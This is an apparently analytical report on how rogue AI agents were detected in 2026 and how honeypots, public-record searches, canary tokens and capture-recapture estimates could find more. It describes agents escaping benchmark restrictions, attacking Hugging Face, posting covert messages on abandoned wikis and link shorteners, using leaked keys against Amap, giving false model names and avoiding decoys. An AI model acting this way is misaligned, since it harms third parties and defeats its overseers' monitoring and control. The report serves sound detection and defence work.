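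The timing of the visit is more informative. The visitor acted about once every eight seconds on average, but about a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than half a second. The longest gaps lasted 30 to 68 seconds and came when it changed tactics. This pattern fits an agent's harness or a person running prepared scripts, but a person would have had to learn the invented tools almost instantly. An agent is the most likely explanation for the combination of unfamiliar tools, quick bursts and repeated changes of method, and "moderate confidence" seems about right.

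Amazon's evidence does not show who, if anyone, sent the agent. A criminal would want cloud credentials and a Bedrock key, but so would an agent that had no operator and needed a model to run on. A criminal operator is more likely because many criminals already steal such keys.

Amazon sells cloud services and security tools, and it released the case around re:Invent, its annual customer conference, together with advice on protecting AI systems. That affects how representative the record is, but doesn't make it unreliable. MadPot records about two billion interactions a day, according to Antipov, and Amazon chose to describe this one in detail. A single example can't show how many similar visits there were.

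### Why the counts cannot be added

| Source | Decoys and period | What it counted | Source addresses | Signs of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Three MCP set-ups, 2025 | No total | No total | None |
| Zenity | Many AI services, 2026 | Nearly 10,000 attack attempts | No total | Three cases of agents using a decoy as their model |
| OffSeq (repost) | One MCP server, May–July 2026 | 1,131 commands, file reads and secret lookups | About 1,000 | None reported |
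| Hammouchi and Lenzini | One server, eight weeks, May–July 2026 | 24,192 requests | 2,342 | None |
| *OllamaDrama* | Four servers, 84 days, June–September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 2,793 | Some prompts that came with tools |
| Lenhard | 14 servers, four weeks, October–November 2026 | 426,832 requests | 11,312 | None reported |
| Faisal (MadPot) | One sensor, 12.7 minutes | 94 actions | One visitor | One probable agent |

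The counts use different units. Zenity counted attack attempts, while Vectoral counted every request, including harmless queries about a server's version. Without such requests, Vectoral's total would fall from 426,832 to about 100,000. A single visit can also produce any number of requests. In *OllamaDrama*, one address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of that paper's total.

Adding up addresses would be no better, because the same scanners visit many decoys. In *OllamaDrama*, 35% of the addresses reached more than one of the four servers. Three of the studies overlapped in time, so some of the same visitors probably appear in all of them. One attacker can also use many addresses, which would make the total too high even within a single study.

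Dividing by the number of decoys and days doesn't solve the problem either. InferD's server received about 430 requests a day, each decoy in *OllamaDrama* about 870 and each of Vectoral's about 1,090. The decoys imitated different products in different places, so the increase from the earliest to the latest doesn't establish that traffic rose. Location alone can make a larger difference than the gap between these rates. The simpler Ollama decoy ran the same software for the same 84 days in both locations, and received 156,169 requests in the Frankfurt cloud and 47,134 at the university.

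Evidence that a visitor was an agent is even harder to combine across honeypots. Zenity read the agents' instructions, Amazon inferred an agent from its behaviour, and Vectoral was collecting data on fraud. If the same agent had visited all three, Zenity could have identified it clearly, Amazon could have classed it as a probable agent, and Vectoral could have recorded only another request for a list of models.

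## How were the runaway agent groups of 2026 found?

Of the best-known runaway agent groups of 2026, Hugging Face's own security system caught the ones that attacked it, and researchers found the others in records that websites keep for other purposes, such as a wiki's edit history. Honeypots caught none of these groups. The first public report came between six days and more than six months after a group's first known activity, depending largely on when somebody thought to look.

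### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate possible attacks from routine noise in its security records. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, several signals together exposed the intrusion earlier that week. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because the safety filters on commercial models blocked requests full of real attack commands. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but did not know which model it used or who was running it.

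Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. A passage from it, quoted in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI dates its agents' first commands on Hugging Face's systems to Saturday 11 July, so detection took roughly two to five days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

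OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice that its agents were out of control. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to agents taking ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, and found that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

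On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, after another internal alert, OpenAI staff found an outside account where the agents had stored stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI offered these credentials to Hugging Face so the company could cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's evidence also included OpenAI's server name and the same outside account.

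Matching credentials are very strong evidence, but finding the match required private records from both companies. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions but no suspect, while OpenAI had misbehaving agents but did not know whom they had attacked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation group METR and a Redwood researcher, later estimated that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the main message board took part.

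### The German wiki

On 4 September, the Nightingale Collective, a research group, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that had received only 20 edits in a decade. The agents had to answer timed research questions and were supposed to read the internet without writing to it. They found a way to post anyway, then used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting round their restrictions.

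The researchers worked from the wiki's edit history, which keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, so they could restore most of the pages that a moderator had deleted. The first successful post dates from 24 May, and activity rose sharply on 16 June. By 19 June, an administrator was deleting the agents' pages, and one agent had noticed. So a person knew about the posts at least 11 weeks before the report, but someone looking after a disused wiki could easily have mistaken them for ordinary spam.

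Three pieces of evidence linked the agents to OpenAI. The agents said they were OpenAI's, which is weak evidence because agents often give false names. The wiki publicly shows its visitors' internet addresses, and addresses connected to OpenAI first appeared there on 21 June. The next day, the agents abruptly stopped posting, apart from a few edits in early July. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had discovered the message board and intervened. Employees of an AI company otherwise had little reason to open a nearly abandoned German wiki at that moment. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its own.

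### Searching for the same agents elsewhere

The published posts gave other people something to search for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* recounts how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to an AI agent and told it to look for similar traces on other sites. Within hours of the first news story about the wiki, Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites that the story had not mentioned. Other investigators used different combinations of the same basic steps:

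1. Start with posts that almost certainly came from the agents, such as those on the wiki.
2. Pick out text that nobody else is likely to have written. One wiki page was called "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5", for example, and the agents reused odd names and phrases.
3. Search other sites for the same text, or have an AI agent do it.
4. Check whether the matching posts date from the same weeks and deal with the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa.
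5. If the site records internet addresses, find out which company they belong to.

An exact match on a long, strange name is good evidence, because two unconnected people would hardly ever invent the same one. The match is more convincing if the post predates 4 September, because anybody could have copied the name from the published data after that. A shared subject is much weaker evidence, because a student might also look up cancer rates in Iowa. Addresses can also mislead. Some led to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but many other companies use it too. The wiki agents had also used addresses from Amazon, the cloud company DigitalOcean and the anonymity network Tor.

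Because this method starts from one group's names and habits, it is also biased toward finding more of that group. It would miss agents from another developer that were working on other questions.

### Swarmchasers and how much it confirmed

Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers who compare their finds on the chat service Discord. In the second week of September, the group said it had traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites. One was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up for a class in 2008. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents edited it nearly 30 times between May and July, leaving links to help one another.

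Most of the finds were only a few posts, and Axios cautions that much of the material had no independent confirmation. Volunteers could read what the agents had written, but on most of the sites they could not tell which company had been running the agents. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki at that point.

Satter and Seetharaman compare the findings of six investigators or groups for Reuters in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found traces on at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 sites, and Nightingale collected credible finds from 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed that there were more than 10 sites, and most named the same core group of wikis, text-storage sites and university link shorteners (services that turn a long web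 address into a short one).

That agreement makes the core group more credible, but it does not amount to six independent confirmations, because many of the investigators started from the same wiki data and could have repeated one another's mistakes. The totals differ partly because investigators required different amounts of evidence before counting a site. They also leave out any site nobody checked. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

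A victim did confirm one later find. On 11 September, the three founders of the startup Parse learned that agents from the wiki group had tried to use their product in June. They searched public records and found short links that contained pieces of computer code. The reassembled code included a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. The founders and their collaborators collected the links from the period of the attack and recovered more than 80,000 pieces of attack code and data.

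Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own evidence. It knew that the attackers had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list of links, which had been public for over two months. After investigations by Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, outsiders could still find a large record of the attack that the victim did not know was public.

### Six months of records at urlquery.net

urlquery.net is a security service that checks suspicious links. Somebody submits a link, the service opens it, and the result usually appears on a public page. Agents discovered that they could use the service to reach parts of the web that their own restrictions blocked, and each attempt left a record with a date and the address they had requested.

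Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, searched these records. On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published tens of thousands of requests that agents had apparently made, in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. The earliest request they attribute to agents with higher confidence was from 6 March, when a visitor looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate methods as each one failed. Thousands of similar requests followed from mid-April. The researchers are less confident that agents made the simpler bursts of requests in November 2025, which looked for statistics on theme parks and the Thai government.

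The records also contained attempts to break into three sources of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents were working on ordinary research questions and tried hacking techniques when they could not get the data in other ways. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of the attempts succeeded, but people can keep their urlquery scans private, so the public record may be incomplete.

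No record on urlquery named the operator. Cable and colleagues compared the activity there with the wiki, where agents had looked for data from many of the same sources by similar methods. Activity on both sites also collapsed on the same day. On that basis, they linked OpenAI to the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute, but not to the one in New Mexico. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and the company acknowledged its involvement. This supports the Australian link but does not show who ran the agents in March, before the first known post on the wiki, or in November.

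### A fleet that was still running

The Transluce report drew more people's attention to urlquery. On 3 October, researchers from several organisations met at a *hackathon*, a short event where teams build software, to make tools for studying the Hugging Face attack. One team member already had a program for analysing urlquery's public records. FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026) describes the team's surprise when a simple count showed that Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba, had become the most frequently scanned site.

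The agents were trying to answer questions such as which entrance to a zoo most Amap users choose. On 4 October, they made 1,810 queries about 213 places, with up to 14 agents working at once. A person would be unlikely to check hundreds of places while repeatedly changing method. The team published a preliminary report the same day. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) followed with the full report, *We found a Chinese fleet*, on 14 October, and date the activity from 28 September to 8 October. They call the group a *fleet*, meaning many similar agents that do not coordinate, because they found no evidence that the agents were working together.

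The team noticed this group because one site's total had suddenly risen. Text matching would not have led them to it, because the group had left no names in common with the OpenAI agents.

To find the operator, the researchers first looked at temporary web inboxes where some agents collected their results. All 17 inboxes they could check had been set up from Tencent Cloud, the cloud service of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Other companies rent computers there too, so the operator was not necessarily Tencent. The agents' requests also carried the label "hysandbox-ats", and in August Tencent had obtained a security certificate for web addresses ending in "hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com". Tencent uses the prefix "HY" for its Hunyuan models.

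FintecDaily still warned that this evidence did not prove Tencent was running the agents. 岳 (2026), in *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图*, reports that a person close to Tencent told the researchers the agents belonged to a temporary project for testing how well other companies' models browse the web. The person said the project had ended and an internal review had found no sign of a break-in. Another informed person confirmed the main facts to 岳 but described the behaviour as normal attempts to complete a task. Udinmwen (2026), in *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud*, also reports that Tencent attributed the activity to third-party AI testing.

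The agents had tried to get past Amap's protections, sometimes using access keys that other people had accidentally published. Most of these attempts failed. Whether the agents were rogue depends on what Tencent's testers had authorised, which the public records do not show.

### Talking to the agents

After the preliminary report appeared, the researchers found a message in one of the inboxes that suggested the agents had read the report. They responded by adding text to it, visible to agents but not to human readers, that advertised a service for fetching data. By the next morning, ten requests for help had arrived. The researchers ran the service themselves with the help of a Claude agent, and used it to ask the visitors about their models, tasks and operator. Eicher and colleagues believe this was the first time outsiders had communicated with a rogue fleet while it was running.

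In one exchange on 7 October, the researchers asked an agent which model it was and whether it was communicating with others. Just under seven minutes later, it replied that it was an automated research agent and that its operator was checking a fact about a public map. It did not name a model. The researchers supplied the data it wanted and asked about its computer. The agent thanked them and said it was running in a restricted Tencent environment called "hysandbox", but declined to give technical details, citing security.

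That reply matched the label in the network records, but it may not be independent evidence. The agents had found the service by reading a report about themselves, so if the report already mentioned Tencent, an agent could have repeated it. The agents also disagreed about whether they were taking a benchmark, undergoing some other evaluation or answering a user's question.

Several agents insisted that they were Claude, and some said they were running in the Claude Code harness. The researchers think they were probably wrong. According to FintecDaily, the style of the agents' code was closer to Tencent's Hunyuan and to GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu. The person close to Tencent said the project used other companies' models and not Hunyuan. If so, the agents could still have been running on either GLM or Claude.

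False names were also common in the Shibboleth honeypot tests. If a warning network had believed the fleet's answers, it would probably have sent its first enquiry to Anthropic, which could have lost days searching its own accounts. The inbox addresses, however, pointed to a company that could switch the agents off.

The conversation also showed a drawback of publishing early. The preliminary report warned the public while the fleet was still active, so the agents could read it too. These agents responded by asking for help, but agents instructed to stay hidden could have moved to another service.

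### Comparing the delays

| Case | First known activity | First public report | Delay | Evidence of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 July | 16 July | 7 days | Matching credentials, server name and outside account |
| German wiki | 24 May | 4 September | 103 days | Agents' own statements, visits from OpenAI addresses, timing |
| urlquery.net | 6 March | 23 September | 201 days | Similar targets, methods and timing to the wiki agents |
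| Tencent Cloud | 28 September | 4 October | 6 days | Inbox addresses, a network label, people with inside knowledge |

The length of each delay depends on what counts as the start. The wiki's delay was 103 days from the first successful post, or 116 days from 11 May, when agents tried to edit a different public wiki. If the November requests on urlquery also came from agents, that delay was about ten months. For Hugging Face, identifying the operator took longer than the warning. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day, 12 days after the first recorded action.

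The two urlquery cases are the most useful to compare because they involve the same service, and its records were public throughout. The delay fell from 201 days to six without a better sensor. In March, nobody is known to have been searching the records for AI agents, but in October somebody had a program ready to do it. This suggests that regularly searching existing records could greatly shorten delays without new equipment.

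The size of the improvement is much less certain. The Tencent fleet was unusually easy to notice because it made so many requests that its target rose to the top of a list. The single task in March would not have pushed its target to the top, so a team running the same count that day could well have missed it. The hackathon also happened to fall within the 11 days when the fleet was active. If nobody had looked until late October, some of the evidence would have been gone, because part of the data the researchers used was already expiring.

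The table also includes only groups that somebody found. If another group began work in April and is still undiscovered in December, its delay is already more than seven months, but the table omits it. An average of the four delays would therefore make detection look faster than it is.

### Could planned sensors have done better?

In two of the cases, someone noticed a sign of trouble early but did not recognise its importance. The wiki's administrator deleted the agents' pages in June, and OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. More sensors would not have solved either problem, because someone who knew what agent activity looked like needed to see the records. The administrator had no obvious place to send them.

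A decoy wiki would at least have made the activity stand out. Twenty edits in ten years is one every six months, so even two in one day would be unusual. If the owner had set an alarm for more than five edits a day, it would have gone off on the agents' first busy day, and certainly during the surge on 16 June, long before the September report. A decoy wiki with no real users could use an even lower limit.

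But the agents would have to choose that wiki. As an invented example, suppose there are 5,000 suitable old wikis and a network adds 100 decoys. If agents pick 25 wikis at random, the chance that they pick at least one decoy is 1 − (5,000/5,100)²⁵, or about 39%. The assumption of random choice is generous, because agents on the German wiki gathered where others had already posted, so 25 sites might represent only five independent choices. With five, the chance falls to about 9%.

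Records from real services avoid this problem because the agents have already chosen the services. Agents used urlquery because it could open pages for them, and they used old wikis because the wikis accepted their posts. Some of the records existed by accident. The designer of a sensor network probably wouldn't have thought of Vanderbilt University's public page of statistics about its short links, but Nolan describes how agents opened one link tens of thousands of times and wrote their searches for crime data into a log that anyone could read.

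A planned network could use both kinds of sensor by running its own decoys and checking the public records of link scanners, old wikis and text-sharing sites every day. It would need to save copies, because the owners of these sites can delete records without knowing that they matter. It would also need to search both for names and phrases from earlier cases and for sudden increases like the one at Amap.

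These cases are a poor guide to how well the same searches would find criminals' agents. In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for the security company Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) explains that OpenAI's agents became traceable because their restrictions pushed them to improvise with public services. Attackers who run swarms on their own equipment need such services less and leave fewer public traces. Fetterman expects their agents to share some habits with OpenAI's, including the way they label their work and the bursts and pauses in their activity. For such attackers, those signs are more likely to appear in a victim's private logs, as they did at Hugging Face, than on a disused wiki.

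## What would the sensors miss?

A network of decoys and public-record searches would miss many agents that go straight to a chosen target, work inside private systems or do harm through ordinary actions such as sending email. Investigators can roughly estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing the results of independent searches, though the estimate is often too low and leaves out agents that no search could have found. Partial coverage can still warn of agents that attack many targets, because each attempt is another chance to detect them.

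### Agents that go straight to a target

OpenAI's agents had a specific reason to attack Hugging Face, and ten thousand decoys at other addresses would not have changed their choice.

Few attackers will deliberately target a decoy, because the company it represents doesn't exist. Operators can still recognise a visitor that seems to have chosen one if they spread their decoys out, which is partly why Zenity Labs put its decoys in several regions and with several cloud providers. A visitor that contacts all of them is probably scanning the internet, while one that contacts a single decoy may have picked it.

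A better remedy is to put decoys inside real organisations that agents have a reason to attack, such as AI developers, sites that host models or test answers, and public data services. Agents attacked several such organisations in 2026. Each organisation would have to agree to take part, and the network would still miss attacks on targets that nobody had predicted.

### Company networks, private accounts and encrypted services

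Once an agent is inside a company, most of its activity stays there. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes break-ins in which attackers used the attack program ARTEX and similar software. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that in one of them an agent listed more than 110,000 entries in the company's internal directory from a single server. A sensor outside the company would have recorded none of this, and it would also miss such activity by an AI insider.

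Private accounts and encrypted services also hide activity. If the agents on the German wiki had shared a private document instead, volunteers could not have searched it. If they had used an encrypted chat service, a sensor on the route would have recorded which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not what the agents wrote. The company that runs such a service could still look for hundreds of new accounts that behave alike, without reading their messages.

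Inside a company, the most promising remedy is the canary token. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines these tokens with software that can intervene while a model is running, so the developer can stop an agent as well as detect it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*, reports that the tokens would have interrupted 93% of escapes in a replay of earlier tests. Those tests used deliberately weak environments, so the rate could be quite different in a well-protected company. If somebody else's agent breaks into a company, the company can't stop the model and can only cut off its access. In either case, the alert goes to the token's owner, and an outside network receives it only if the owner passes it on.

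### Infrastructure bought for the purpose

According to Fetterman, OpenAI's agents used public services partly because they had no working web browser. An attacker can rent servers and install a browser, a database and a private message board, so that the agents don't need public services or leave traces on them. If the agents keep their notes in the attacker's own database, volunteers have no edit history to find.

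One remedy is to plant sensors that attackers take with them, such as fake keys that report when someone tries to use them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small set of honeypots, run by hrbrmstr and Glenn Thorpe, that offer visitors files containing fake AWS keys. In early September, somebody tried to use a stolen key from a machine that had never contacted any of the honeypots, so the key exposed a machine that the honeypots alone could not have recorded. hrbrmstr attributes the thefts to a script, not an AI agent, but a fake key would work the same way if an agent stole it.

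### Regions and languages with few sensors

The wave of attacks with ARTEX and similar programs appeared in Asia in September 2026 and then spread, according to *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (Marchive, 2026). A network with few sensors in Asia could have missed the first weeks, when a warning would have been most useful to the rest of the world. Holoscope, the distributed telescope, has no site in Asia. Palisade Research's *llm honeypot* describes decoys in 10 countries, a wider spread that still leaves most countries without one.

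A decoy's location matters most if an attacker is targeting Japanese manufacturers or Indonesian government offices, because a decoy with an English login page and an American address won't be among the targets. Local universities and security teams could host more convincing decoys, with file names and documents in the local language.

Searches of public records have the same weakness. A volunteer who looks for English phrases will miss agents that write their notes in Chinese. Researchers noticed the Tencent fleet by counting requests, which works in any language, but someone who reads the language still has to work out what the agents were doing.

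### Records that somebody deletes or never keeps

An agent's activity on a public service can be visible to anyone at the time, yet impossible to find later if the service deletes its records. On urlquery.net, the activity that researchers linked to OpenAI collapsed on 22 June, and their report came out on 23 September. If the service had deleted its records after 90 days, everything from before 25 June, including most of the evidence, would have been gone by the day of the report.

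Daily copies of the public records would prevent most of this loss. They would also contain many records of ordinary people, so the network would need rules on how long to keep the copies.

Copying doesn't help with records that were never public, such as an agent's own messages and internal tool calls. Developers can address this for their own agents by keeping full logs long enough for a victim to ask about them months later. There may be no remedy when the agent belongs to an attacker, who can delete everything.

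### Harm through permitted actions

An agent can do harm without breaking into anything. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and there was also a campaign to persuade a project's maintainer to approve a contribution. None of this required an escape from the test environment. Honest programmers submit code and write to maintainers every day, so a sensor built to detect break-ins would have detected nothing unusual.

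Email is even harder to monitor. Tracebit reports that in one of the ARTEX intrusions, an agent used an application's ordinary notification feature to email more than 1,300 people inside the organisation, and remarks that nobody has a detection rule for that. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published a message from a sender that described itself as an autonomous Claude agent. It said it had a rented server, $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10, and that its rules included never claiming to be human. An agent without such a rule could send a message that looked like any other, and the only record would be in the recipient's inbox.

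Purchases leave records only with the seller and the payment company. An agent that pays for a server with its own earnings looks like any other customer, even if nobody authorised it to keep running.

A network could set up decoys for these actions too, such as unused email addresses, a small online shop or a software project with an invented maintainer. But the addresses would also receive spam, and the fake project might waste an honest programmer's time. Reports from recipients would catch more of these actions, provided people had somewhere to send them. For a developer's own agents, prevention is simpler than detection. Bhushan attributes the problem to agents being able to do more than their operators meant to allow, and an agent that can't post or send email can't misuse either.

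### Agents that avoid decoys

Pasquini and colleagues note that experiments show attacking agents can sometimes recognise honeypots and avoid them. The sensors would miss these agents, and the count of alerts could understate the number of attacks, because agents that avoid decoys may still attack real systems.

*Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to study what happens when intruders can check whether a password or key is real. Under some conditions, making checks easier forces the defender to mix fewer fakes among the keys that intruders are willing to use. For example, with invented numbers, intruders might use 90 real keys and 10 fake ones a month before the defender cuts back, and 90 real and 5 fake afterward. Alerts would halve, but the intruders would do just as much damage. In the model, this can happen even if no intruder ever runs a check, because the possibility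 of checking is enough to make the defender use fewer fakes.

The model is theoretical and doesn't show how often this happens, but it gives a reason to compare decoy alerts with confirmed break-ins at real organisations. If alerts fall while break-ins hold steady, the agents are probably still active.

### Estimating what every search missed

Investigators can't count the cases they missed, but they can estimate the number with *capture–recapture*. Ecologists developed the method to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If a third of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about a third of the population.

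The same reasoning works for searches. Let *n*₁ be the number of cases that one search finds, *n*₂ the number that another finds and *m* the number that both find. If the searches are independent, the share of the second search's cases that the first also found should be close to the share of all cases that the first found:

*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the unknown total. Rearranging gives

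*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one team searches old wikis and finds 20 groups of agents, while another searches the logs of link scanners and finds 15, and 5 groups appear in both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Together the teams have found 30 different groups, so about 30 more remain unseen.

Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013) used a more elaborate version of capture-recapture in *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture* to estimate how many internet addresses were in use. Contacting every address directly found about 525 million. Adding six other sources, including Wikipedia's edit logs and a gaming platform's server logs, raised the count to 714 million. From the overlaps between sources, they estimated a total of 950 to 1,090 million, so the seven sources together had probably missed roughly a quarter to a third of the addresses.

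How much the sensors miss also depends on what investigators count. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared 80 days of data from two lists of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. It estimated that the lists included about 40% of the scams but 80% of the blocks of 256 IP addresses that hosted them. One block can host several scams, so a list needs only one of them to include the block. Similarly, a sensor network that misses most of a fleet's visits may still identify the fleet.

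### How dependence biases the estimate

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the simple method: the population stays the same between searches, every case has the same nonzero chance of capture, the searches are independent, and nobody mistakes one case for another. Searches for AI agents in 2026 would have violated all four.

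Independence is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose there really are 60 groups, and the two searches again find 20 and 15.

| How the searches are related | Groups in both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The second team follows the first team's leads | 10 | 30 |
| The searches are independent | 5 | 60 |
| The teams mostly search different places | 2 | 150 |

If one search is more likely to find a group that the other has found (positive dependence), the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Negative dependence has the opposite effect.

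*On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes two causes of dependence, one of which is communication between the searches, whether planned or not. This clearly happened in September 2026, when many investigators worked from the same German wiki posts. Two of the totals they reported were 18 and 23 sites. If 12 sites were on both lists (an invented figure), the formula would give a total of about 35, which would probably be too low.

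The other cause is that some groups are easier to find than others, which matters even if the teams never speak. Suppose 20 of the 60 groups are careless and 40 are careful, and each team independently finds 60% of the careless groups but only 5% of the careful ones. Each team finds 14 groups on average, and about 7.3 of them are the same. The estimate is then 14 × 14 / 7.3, or about 27, which is less than half the true total. Both lists consist mostly of careless groups, so they overlap heavily and the searches look more complete than they are.

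Positive dependence is common in disease and population surveillance, according to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017). It seems likely for AI agents too. But unequal chances of capture don't always lower the estimate. They can bias it in arbitrary ways, according to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024). For example, if one search is good at finding Chinese-speaking agents and the other is good at finding English-speaking ones, the overlap will be small and the estimate will be too high.

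Mistakes in the lists can also make the estimate too high. If 5 of the first team's 20 groups were really spammers that only that team had recorded, the estimate should have been 15 × 15 / 5 = 45 instead of 60. If the teams give one group two different names, they will fail to count it in the overlap. Such mismatches are a serious risk when agents lie about which model they run on.

A third search can help show whether the first two were independent. Suppose it finds 24 groups, and each of the first two searches had found 12 of those. If the first two were independent, about 6 of the 24 should appear in both. If 10 do, the two searches are probably dependent, and Zander and colleagues use a statistical model to correct for this. The correction usually assumes that no dependence involves all the searches at once, so it could fail if all three teams started from the same published posts.

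Running more searches cannot correct for cases that no search could capture. Zander and colleagues could not estimate the number of servers hidden inside private networks because none of their sources could record them. Similarly, searches of public websites can only support an estimate of the number of agent groups that leave public traces. Adding data from canary tokens inside companies would cover some of the groups that don't.

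### When a few sensors are enough

A sensor network may still be worth building, because a warning doesn't require a complete count. One well-recorded visit could be very valuable even if the network missed a hundred others. The forum post *we need a lot more rogue agent honeypots* presents decoys as this kind of advance warning.

Repeated incidents are much easier to detect than single ones. A network that would catch only 3% of incidents has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one of 100 independent incidents. Even a few sensors can be enough. In the thefts that hrbrmstr recorded, one operator returned repeatedly from six machines over six days and took 53 fake keys from a small set of honeypots, so the operator would have been detected even if half of those visits had been missed.

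Agents that search widely are also more likely to be detected. Tracebit ran a version of ARTEX 59 times in a test account containing nine traps, and the agents touched a canary in every run. With five of the six models, the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. One control panel showed that ARTEX had tested 248 of 349 items. If five of those items had been decoys, an agent testing 248 at random would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of missing them all. But Tracebit's agents started inside the test account, so its result doesn't show that sensors elsewhere on the internet would have caught them.

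The argument depends on the incidents being at least partly independent. If 100 agents all work from the same list of targets, and there is a 3% chance that the list includes a decoy, the chance of catching any of them is 3%, not 95%, because repeated attempts can't hit a decoy that isn't on the list. The 95% figure also assumes that somebody recognises the hit, which the German wiki's administrator apparently did not do.

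The first hit also has to come early enough to be useful. Tracebit cites a case from Google's investigators in which an attacker went from a first compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. If the network's first hit comes on the fortieth of 100 attacks, it can help the last 60 targets but not the first 39. That would still be a good result for a campaign of many small break-ins, but a poor one if the first attack did most of the harm.

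Partial coverage is therefore most useful against noisy criminal campaigns and large fleets of agents, and least useful against an agent that already has what it needs and makes few further attempts, such as a copied model running on rented computers that somebody keeps paying for.

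## How often would an alarm be wrong?

AI agents have been so rare at public honeypots that most alarms from one would be wrong unless its test for agents made fewer than about one mistake per million events. Alarms should become more reliable as agents become common. But most of the new agents will be doing what somebody asked them to, and traffic alone doesn't show whether an agent has permission.

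### Why rare targets produce false alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do about 10,000 healthy ones. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of relying on the 99% and ignoring how rare the disease is.

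Bayes' rule gives the general calculation. For a honeypot, it is

P(agent | alarm) = P(agent) × P(alarm | agent) / [P(agent) × P(alarm | agent) + P(other) × P(alarm | other)]

The result is the chance that an alarm is right. P(agent) is the base rate, P(alarm | agent) is the share of agents that the test catches, and P(alarm | other) is the share of everything else that it wrongly flags.

In their first three months, Reworr and Volkov recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible agents. Suppose those eight were the only real agents and a test catches all of them. If the test also flags 1 in 10,000 of the other interactions, it raises 813 false alarms, so 8 of its 821 alarms are correct.

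| Other events wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,131 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 813 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8 | 50% |
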